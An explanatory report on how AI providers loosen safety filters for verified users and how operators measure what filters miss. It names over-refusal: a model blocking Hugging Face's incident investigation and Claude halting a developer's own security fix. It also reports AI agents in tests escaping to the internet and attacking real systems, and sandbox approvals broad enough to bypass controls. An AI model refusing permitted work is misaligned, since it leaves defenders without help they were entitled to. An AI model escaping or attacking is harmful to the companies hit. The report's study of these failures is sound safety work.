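AI companies have begun to check who some of their users are. A professional proves her identity once, and the company applies a more lenient filter to her account.

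### How identity changes the odds

The example in the first section had 10 million exchanges a day, including 100,000 look-alikes and 100 harmful requests. Suppose the two kinds are worded so similarly that no classifier can tell them apart. The company now verifies the people who send half the look-alikes, and one harmful request a day comes from a stolen verified account.

| Sender | Look-alikes | Harmful requests | Chance that such a request is harmful |
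|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, before verification | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,001 |
| Verified users | 50,000 | 1 | 1 in 50,001 |
| Everyone else | 50,000 | 99 | 1 in 506 |

The same request is about 100 times as likely to be harmful from an unverified user as from a verified one. Under the rule that sets thresholds by weighing misses against false alarms, if a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the company should block the request from an unverified user and answer it for a verified one. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, it should block both, so a sensible programme keeps some prohibitions for everyone.

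Verification also shortens the general review queue. The filter in that example raised 6,080 alerts a day, 5,000 of them on look-alikes. Suppose half the look-alikes move to a separate verified group and, for simplicity, all the harmful requests stay behind. The general queue then has 3,580 alerts, 41% fewer than before: 90 on harmful requests, 2,500 on look-alikes and 990 on ordinary exchanges. Precision rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, so a team that reads 1,000 alerts a day at random would see about 25 harmful requests instead of 15.

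The company may not need to verify many people to get this result. If each person had 40 look-alikes a day, like the security researcher in the first section, 1,250 people would account for all 50,000.

Letting verified professionals past the filter may leave unverified users worse off. In the bell-curve example with look-alikes at 5% of traffic and a budget of 1,000 alerts, removing half the look-alikes lets the operator lower its threshold from 4.06 to 3.79. Recall among the remaining users rises from 14% to 22%, but the chance that one of their look-alikes sets off the filter also rises, from 2.0% to 3.7%. A hobbyist who can't get verified would see nearly twice as many false alarms as before. The operator can avoid this by leaving the threshold at 4.06, but then the only gain is a shorter queue.

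### Anthropic's programme for security work

Anthropic started its verification programme for security professionals in April 2026 with a single level of access, and expanded it to three in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
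| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Proof of identity, a description of the work | Also proof of professional testing, such as an accreditation | Also proof of authority to test such systems |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

Individuals need a paid plan and a physical identity document, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their business registration. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference.

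The evidence used to verify professionals is better proof of who they are than of whether a particular job is authorised. Company and government testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the filter can't check that approval when a request arrives. A dishonest tester could still target a system she has no right to test, though she would be doing so under her employer's name and with her requests on record.

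Approval also covers only the organisation's own systems unless Anthropic separately approves outside work. Penetration testing firms need this second approval because they work on their clients' systems. Anthropic aims to decide on it in about a week.

The programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, so someone who wants Fable's abilities with fewer interruptions uses Mythos, its less restricted version. Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology filter also stays in place, so a verified penetration tester gets no extra help with biological viruses.

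Anthropic requires most members to let it store their conversations to check for misuse. By default, people review the exchanges that its automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time.

### Biology and OpenAI's programmes

Biologists had to wait longer for access. In late August 2026, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, though it had just enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to Mythos. Anthropic also told applicants for its rare disease grants that projects likely to trigger the biology filter might qualify for exemptions.

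By November, life scientists could apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program for the newest model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the program as open to vetted researchers but does not specify what evidence they need or how long a decision takes. Results on the same page suggest that the exemption may matter more than the choice of model. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off.

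OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, but not to biologists without an institution. OpenAI reviews each institution's biosafety and security controls, among other things, before giving it a less restricted version of its services.

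OpenAI runs a programme for security work called Trusted Access for Cyber, which individuals can join. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the programme on April 30, allowing only verified defenders to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model specialised for security. Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, writes that he enrolled in OpenAI's programme before applying to Anthropic's, and finds the two similar.

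### When the investigator gets blocked

Verification helps only people who complete it before they need it. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-hosted model to help investigate. Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty* that the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, delayed Hugging Face's response. Bianco works for Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, so his account is second-hand. He doesn't name the model that refused or say how long the delay lasted.

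Bianco's "safety penalty" is the work that defenders lose when a filter meant for the general public stops them. After each refusal, an analyst has to do the task by hand, while an attacker picks a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco thinks this loss was acceptable when the leading closed models reasoned far better than open ones. In his view, open-weight models have since mostly caught up, and the closed models' filters have become stricter. He advises security teams to measure how often their model refuses and to have a fallback ready.

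A company that may need Defense Access for incident response or malware analysis should apply before anything goes wrong, because two days is a short wait in a quiet month but far too long during an attack. After approval, an administrator must still switch the access on in most business products, and Mythos takes about five business days to reach customers of other cloud providers.

Anthropic warns verified members that the filter may still block some work their tier allows. A security team would benefit from testing a few of its past investigations on the verified account and keeping an open-weight model available in case the filter blocks the next one. Bianco says most organisations lack Hugging Face's skill at switching models in a crisis, but a small team can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company.

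In an emergency, a provider could give an established customer a day's access immediately and check the documents afterwards. Attackers would soon learn to fake emergencies, so this temporary access should cover only tasks such as reading logs and explaining captured malware.

The argument about attackers' freedom is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, because blocking those tasks slows defenders and hardly hinders anyone else. It is weaker for abilities that only the newest closed models have. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that early access for selected organisations gave them time to fix flaws before criminals could use models of similar strength. An operator can check which case applies by giving a sample of blocked requests to the best open-weight model. If that model completes them, the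 block probably does little good.

### Passports and stored conversations

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a first-hand complaint from an engineer who asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. The engineer read the requirements for verification and objected to nearly all of them: the wait of several days, the request for his passport or identity card, the loss of any exemption from data storage, and the chance that Anthropic would turn him down anyway. He used GLM 5.3 on a European host instead. It confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked that the fix worked.

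Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The current target for Defense Access is two days, down from seven business days in the early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Organisations that already have a storage exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work, whereas an earlier application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded them.

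His main complaint is harder to answer, because Anthropic says nobody needs verification for everyday secure development or to patch known problems. If he was only fixing his own code, the filter made a mistake, and the remedy offered was to show a passport. He also wanted to know whether published exploits would work against his product, though, and that does fall under Defense Access. Verification is reasonable for ambiguous requests, but it is a poor substitute for fixing false alarms on clearly harmless ones, because it moves the work of correcting them from the company to the user.

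The engineer also points out that nobody asks for identification when he buys a knife. But shops do ask for it in other cases, and pharmacies won't hand over strong opioids without a prescription. The comparison helps his case only if the model is more like a knife than like those drugs, which is the point in dispute.

Storing conversations has a clearer purpose. When a filter blocks less in advance, the company relies more on finding misuse afterwards, which requires a record. Anthropic keeps conversations with Mythos for 30 days by default. But a security team's conversations may contain customers' data and descriptions of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to a thief.

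Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the conversations on storage they control, where automated monitoring would still run. Anthropic would then hold less sensitive material, but this option isn't available yet. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't support human review of flagged exchanges, which the programme normally requires, so only organisations exempt from storage can use the programme there.

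### Who is left out

A researcher working alone can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however good her record. She can confirm that a flaw is real, but only organisations may get access to develop exploits. The early October version of the page lists other reasons for refusal, such as the laws of the country where an organisation operates, the risk that someone could force it to share its access, and military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

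Independent researchers do get approved at the lowest level, sometimes quickly. AppSec Santa published a security researcher's account of being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. The researcher thinks the system responded only to the type of work at first, and took the person into account after verification. This happened in the programme's early weeks, when it had only one level and probably fewer applicants.

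Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the broader concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm without access may lose customers to one that has it. Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, and decides which other firms may build products on Mythos. It may have good safety reasons for each decision, but a rejected competitor would find that hard to check. Published criteria help, and an appeal to someone outside the company would help more.

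People without access to Mythos can still get some of its results. Claude Security uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers never give Mythos instructions directly, so a dishonest customer has much less opportunity to steer it towards an attack. Anthropic applies the same principle to outside firms: it accepts applications for services in which the firm's own staff run the model and customers see only finished reports, but it does not yet accept them for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

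This suits a hospital that wants its software patched, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to follow an unexpected lead, because she can't ask follow-up questions.

### Stolen and misused accounts

A verified account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one because its filter blocks less. The risk that at least one account is stolen also grows with the number of users. If each account had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, a team of 75 would have a 7% chance of losing at least one, and a company with 1,000 users would have a 63% chance. This is a good reason to cap the number of people with Red Team Access.

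Anthropic also requires members to secure their accounts. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code. At least every seven days, members must also replace the keys their software uses to connect to the model, so a stolen key stops working within a week. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require a login method that resists fake login pages and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

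Those background checks are aimed at dishonest insiders, who don't need to steal anyone's credentials. Identity verification is also aimed at them, because an employee who misuses the model knows that investigators can find her. It doesn't deter a thief using someone else's name.

The ordinary filter would be a poor way to monitor verified users. In the example above, they send 50,000 look-alikes and one harmful request a day. A classifier that flags 5% of look-alikes and 90% of harmful requests would raise about 2,500 false alerts a day and at most one true alert, a precision of about 0.04%. Monitoring these users therefore has to rely more on changes in behaviour. A login from a new country, or a tester who suddenly starts targeting a company that isn't her client, is stronger evidence of theft or misuse than another request for an exploit.

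### Approvals, remaining blocks and abuse

Anthropic's programme page gives target times for decisions and notes that demand is delaying Red Team reviews, but it does not include an approval rate or actual waiting times. An approval rate would still leave out people who read the requirements and never applied, as the engineer with the one-line fix seems to have done. To count them, the company would have to compare the number of users repeatedly blocked on security work with the number who apply.

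The page says that verified users still face some false blocks, but again gives no rate. Anthropic's comparison of its newest models measures the benefit of looser safeguards only indirectly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes this gap, about one task in 140, to Fable's safeguards. The gap is probably much larger in security work, but for those tests Anthropic lists a score for Mythos 5.2 and none for Fable 5.2.

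Anthropic could test the tiers directly by sending the same few hundred legitimate security requests from an ordinary account and from an account in each tier, then publishing how many the filter stopped on each account.

The programme page gives no count of abuse by verified users either. Even a count of zero among 1,000 members in a year would be consistent with a true rate as high as about three in 1,000, or higher if monitoring missed some cases.

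## Checking what a loosened filter misses

Operators exempt verified people from part of a filter, and they also exempt some kinds of activity. When something harmless keeps triggering the same rule, they write an exception for it, and those false alarms stop at once. Finding out whether the exception also stopped some real alarms is much harder, because nobody has a reason to review an exchange that raises no alert.

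### Exceptions that nobody removes

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced what happens to such exceptions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that security teams use to search their logs for attacks. One rule raises an alert when an important scheduled task on a Windows computer is deleted or disabled. Microsoft's antivirus program Defender removes and re-creates its own tasks when it upgrades, so each upgrade triggered the rule. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exception for accounts whose names end in a dollar sign, which belong to machines rather than people. The exception was sensible, but the rule includes no date for reconsidering it.

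The researchers examined 8,234 revisions, made over nine years, that changed what a rule detects. They counted a revision as adding an exception if the set of excluded conditions grew and the rule's coverage did not. They included the second requirement because maintainers who extend a rule to detect something new often add an exception at the same time, and the rule then catches more than before. In 31% of the additions, the maintainer only added an entry to an existing list, a change that earlier research on the structure of rules couldn't detect.

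To check the method, one person labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' explanations. Of the revisions that the method had classed as added exceptions, the labeller could decide 58 and agreed with the method on 48 (83%). The researchers estimate that the method finds about 91% of all added exceptions. These figures are approximate because the labeller couldn't decide 27 of the 120 revisions and nobody repeated the labelling. The maintainers' notes offer some independent support, since 31% of those on added exceptions mention a false alarm or something similar, compared with 3% of those on unrelated revisions.

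Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exceptions are still in force after three years. About half of the removals happened within six months, three quarters within a year, and almost none after two years.

One rule fires when a program loads a Windows component that handles backup copies, which ransomware often does just before it encrypts a victim's files. Of the 27 exceptions added to the rule, 24 remain, and a maintainer rewrote the other three in a different form. One of the remaining exceptions covers everything in the Program Files folder. Its author left a comment asking users to replace the folder with the names of the backup programs they run, but the exception has not changed in the public version for three and a half years.

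The study found no sign that maintainers reconsider an exception sooner when no other rule detects the same attack technique. On rules that provide the only coverage, 63 of 71 exceptions (89%) are still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with only 71 cases, the study could also have missed a modest effect. It judged coverage as of April 2026, so a rule that is now the only one for its technique may not have been when the maintainer wrote the exception.

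Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exceptions last because people review a rule when it fires, and an exception stops it from firing on the activity that somebody would need to reconsider. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. A long-lasting exception isn't necessarily wrong, since a harmless program may stay harmless for years.

### What carries over to AI filters

AI companies also hear far more about false alarms than about missed harm, so they have reason to add exceptions and little reason to remove them.

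Users also write their own exceptions. OpenAI's programming tool Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, a restricted area where they can do little damage, and needs approval to run anything outside it. Users can approve some commands in advance. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". A Python program can do almost anything, so this exception allows nearly everything the sandbox was meant to prevent.

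The SigmaHQ study also recommends which exceptions to review first. An attacker without special privileges could match 64% of the file paths named in exceptions by choosing the right filename. An AI policy has the same weakness if it makes an exception for users who say they are testing their own systems, which anybody can claim. An exception for verified accounts is more like one for a protected system folder, which an attacker has to break into first. The study recommends starting with the 12% of paths that were both easy to match and broad.

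Counts of exceptions can't be compared between SigmaHQ rules and AI filters. In a SigmaHQ rule, adding a filename to a list makes the rule ignore that file and changes nothing else. A classifier that works from a written policy has to interpret it, so a new sentence permitting malware analysis could make the classifier stricter or looser on requests that the sentence doesn't mention. Two AI filters with ten exceptions each may have loosened by very different amounts, and the operator can find out only by running them. But a company that retrains its classifier from a revised policy, as Anthropic did for biology, has a chance to reconsider every old exception at once.

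The policy can also differ between customers. According to OpenAI's documentation for the automated reviewer in Codex, the standard policy is in a public repository, and companies and individual users can customise it. A test of the standard policy doesn't show what the customised versions miss.

A filter can keep logging flagged exchanges even when an exception stops it from blocking them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use turned off both blocking and logging for contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. For eleven months, no alerts reached a reviewer, while about 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't cover the platforms these contractors used.

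### Why random checks find so little

The obvious way to find misses is to read a random sample of unflagged exchanges, which works when misses are fairly common. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labelled conversations between programmers as toxic or not, and a second automated check picked out the labels most likely to be wrong. People then read 4,800 conversations that both steps had passed as harmless and found that four were toxic (0.083%, with a 95% interval from 0.023% to 0.213%).

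That is a rough but usable estimate of how much toxicity remains among the conversations that passed. The paper calls it a false-negative rate, but it isn't the share of toxic conversations that the system missed, which also depends on how many it caught. In the first section's example, however, only about one in a million unflagged exchanges is harmful, so a sample of 4,800 would have about a 0.5% chance of containing even one.

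If a share p of unflagged exchanges is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−p × n)

The chance of finding no missed harm falls to 5% when p × n is about 3. An operator that finds none in n exchanges can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of missed harm is below 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. By the same rule, if there is one missed case per million exchanges, the operator has to read about 3 million to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At five minutes each, that would take 250,000 hours. A team that reads 1,000 exchanges a day would need more than eight years.

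Finding no harm in a smaller sample is weak evidence that the filter misses little. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find no harm, the rate of missed harm could still be 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 cases in a day's traffic of 10 million exchanges. The filter in the example catches 90 cases a day, so its recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

Even when harm is much more common, a random sample may contain too few cases to measure recall precisely. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. A language model judge flagged conversations about suicide or self-harm, and clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's labels. The clinicians found six with such content, all of which the judge had flagged.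 Its measured recall was therefore 100%, but the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%. If only one conversation in 100,000 had been relevant, the clinicians would have had to read about 600,000 to find six.

### Looking just below the threshold

Missed cases are easier to find among exchanges that almost raised an alert. In the bell-curve example with look-alikes at 5% of traffic, the filter misses eight or nine of the day's 10 harmful exchanges. A reviewer who picks unflagged exchanges at random has to read about 117,000 on average to find one. Among the 1,000 exchanges that score just below the threshold, the average rate is one missed case per 1,300 exchanges.

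This check is particularly useful when an operator has just raised the threshold, as Stamatis and colleagues did. Their judge assessed each conversation four times. In a sample of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, clinicians reviewed any that the judge flagged at least once and Ash's own safety classifier hadn't caught. That threshold produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. For 10,000 conversations from December, the researchers required at least three flags out of four.

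| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flags needed for review | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed suicide or self-harm content | 45 (16%) | 35 (51%) |
| Confirmed, but the user got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The stricter rule cut the clinicians' work by three quarters. Confirmed cases also fell, from 45 to 35, and it is unclear from the totals alone whether the new threshold missed some or December had fewer. But the September batch included 318 conversations with only one or two flags, which the December rule would have dropped. No user at risk went without crisis resources in any of these conversations, so by the rule of three the rate of such failures in this group is probably below about 0.94%. All three failures in September had three or four flags, so the stricter rule would have caught them too.

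That is decent evidence that the change was safe, but only under a narrow definition of a miss. Some of the 318 conversations may have contained suicidal thoughts that the judge underrated and Ash handled well by itself. Developers of a filter for weapons requests can't count on the model to respond correctly when the filter fails.

Reading exchanges near the threshold also overlooks harm that scores very low. In the bell-curve example, those 1,000 exchanges contain less than a tenth of the missed cases. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier didn't flag the messages, although the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. Such a conversation may score far below the threshold.

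An operator can reduce this problem by sampling every range of scores, most heavily near the threshold, and multiplying each harmful exchange it finds by the number of exchanges that one represents. The resulting estimate of missed harm will be unstable, because a single harmful exchange from the lowest range may represent thousands of others.

### Searching old records after an incident

Once an operator learns of one missed case, it can search its records for similar ones. A language model can do the first reading, so the search can cover far more than a random sample.

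In 2026, several AI models that Anthropic was testing reached the open internet, and some attacked real companies' systems. According to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar, the earliest case went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four cases came from tests built by the same outside company.

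These cases involved AI agents in tests, not users with harmful requests, but they show how rare a serious case can be. With four cases in 481 million transcripts, Anthropic would have had to randomly sample about 254 million, more than half, for a 95% chance of including at least one. The search also depended on another company noticing the problem first. The congressman's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught these cases.

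The Next Web reports that Anthropic also used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had sent in their 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

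This is only partly reassuring, because the model that did the reading can miss harm just as the original filter can. Anthropic concluded that other similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

A search after an incident provides realistic examples, and each confirmed miss belongs in the operator's test set, along with a few reworded versions. The operator can't use the search to estimate the filter's recall, because it finds only cases that resemble the first one.

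### Inserting test cases

An operator can measure recall by adding harmful exchanges that it wrote or collected itself and counting how many the filter catches. If it adds 50 and the filter catches 45, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 97%. If the true recall were 78%, the filter would catch 45 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 97%, the filter would catch 45 or fewer about as rarely.

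The interval is wide, but it narrows down the number of missed cases far more than a random sample does. If the filter catches 90 real cases a day and its recall is between 78% and 97%, it misses between about 3 and 25 a day. Reading 10,000 random samples could show only that the number was below 3,000. The fifty test cases give an upper limit more than a hundred times lower and require only 0.5% as much reading.

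But this calculation assumes the test cases resemble real ones. If half of real misuse relies on a disguise that isn't in the test set, and the filter misses all of it, true recall is 45% while measured recall is still 90%. Inserting 500 cases of the same kind would narrow the interval to about five percentage points without correcting this error.

The choice of categories can also change the result. Trębacz and colleagues tested the automated reviewer in Codex against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that the AI reads. The reviewer stopped 99.3% of the synthetic attacks in three categories. When they included other categories, such as destructive deletions and tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That may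 be right, but a reader who sees only the 99.3% would think the reviewer missed fewer than one attack in 100.

To measure end-to-end recall, the operator has to send the test cases through the whole process, including human review, because feeding them straight to the classifier tests only the classifier. Suppose the filter flags 45 of the 50 cases, and reviewers open all 45 in time and judge 36 correctly. End-to-end recall is then 72%, with an interval from about 58% to 84%. The true figure may be lower, because the test cases make harm more common in the queue, which may make reviewers more likely to notice it.

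### The Guardian update

An operator has to repeat both these tests and the look-alike tests after revising its filter, because a change that improves one result can worsen the other. This seems to have happened to Guardian, the automated reviewer in Codex, in July 2026.

Guardian is a separate AI agent that approves or denies actions outside the sandbox, so that users don't have to. Before OpenAI deployed it internally, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on real traffic, where it approved 99.1% of the actions that users themselves had approved. They also tested it on synthetic cases, because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. In these cases, Codex did something dangerous that the user hadn't asked for, such as weakening a security setting. Guardian denied 90.3% of these actions.

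*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a blog post about Codex, reports that after OpenAI released new instructions for Guardian on July 9, Guardian began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. It also flagged scripts that replace old passwords and keys, and the routine publishing of software packages. OpenAI restored the previous version on July 13. The release note, as quoted in the post, attributes this to "a prompting regression". The note supports the post's account of the reversal, but the post is the only source for the list of blocked tasks, and it doesn't report how often Guardian blocked them.

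The post says the new instructions were meant to help detect dangerous actions better. Testing only dangerous actions could not have revealed the problem, because a reviewer that denied everything would score perfectly. A small test on ordinary work would probably have revealed it. If Guardian wrongly denied even 10% of ordinary uploads, a test of 50 uploads would have had a 99.5% chance of showing at least one denial. We don't know whether OpenAI repeated its earlier tests before the July release.

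Tests can catch a change to such a reviewer's instructions that blocks everyday work, even though, as the post argues, no set of tests can guarantee that the new instructions are better in every respect.

Developers noticed the false alarms, and OpenAI reversed the change within four days. If the new instructions had instead made Guardian too lenient, the only effect developers would have seen is fewer interruptions. The SigmaHQ exceptions suggest how long such a change can last.

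Detecting a loss of recall also takes a larger test. If an old version catches 45 of 50 harmful cases and a new one catches 42 of another 50, the difference could easily be chance. To detect a fall from 90% to 85% reliably, an operator would need about 700 harmful cases for each version. It needs fewer if it runs the same cases through both versions, because staff can then read every case on which the verdict changed. If the operator returns to the old version, it should run the cases again, because that version will miss the same harmful cases it missed before.

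### Figures to publish together

OpenAI says it knowingly accepted "modestly reduced recall" in another tool, an agent that reviews code, in exchange for fewer false alarms. It reasons that developers will bypass a noisy tool, so a slightly less thorough one that they trust may catch more in practice. That is a good argument for finding bugs, and it may hold for some safety filters too. Outsiders can judge the tradeoff only if the company publishes both the reduction in false alarms and the loss of recall.

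Suppose an operator uses the second classifier from the section on sorting alerts and adds an exception for explaining captured malware. Each day, the exception removes 300 false alerts and 10 real ones. The operator measures recall by running the same 500 test cases before and after the change. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, with 95% interval | 81% (77% to 84%) | 71% (67% to 75%) |
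| Precision | 12% | 19% |
| Alerts per day | 680 | 370 |
| Share of alerts reviewed | 100% | 100% |
| Median delay before review | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Exceptions in force | None | One, a week old, owned by the malware team |

With the exception, the filter misses 29 harmful exchanges in 100 instead of 19, as the first row shows. Without that row, the exception would look like a clear success, because alerts fall by almost half, reviewers respond sooner, and a larger share of what they read is real. Somebody should have to decide whether the additional misses are acceptable, which depends on the harm.

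Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest giving each exception an expiry or review date, so that somebody has to decide to keep it. They also suggest checking, when somebody proposes an exception, whether any other rule would still catch the same attack. On each review date, an AI company could ask the exception's owner to rerun the harmful test cases closest to the exception, and let it lapse if nobody reruns them.

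A company has good reason not to publish the wording of its exceptions, because an attacker could phrase a request to fit them. The company can still publish how many exceptions there are, how old each one is, which team owns it and when someone last tested it.
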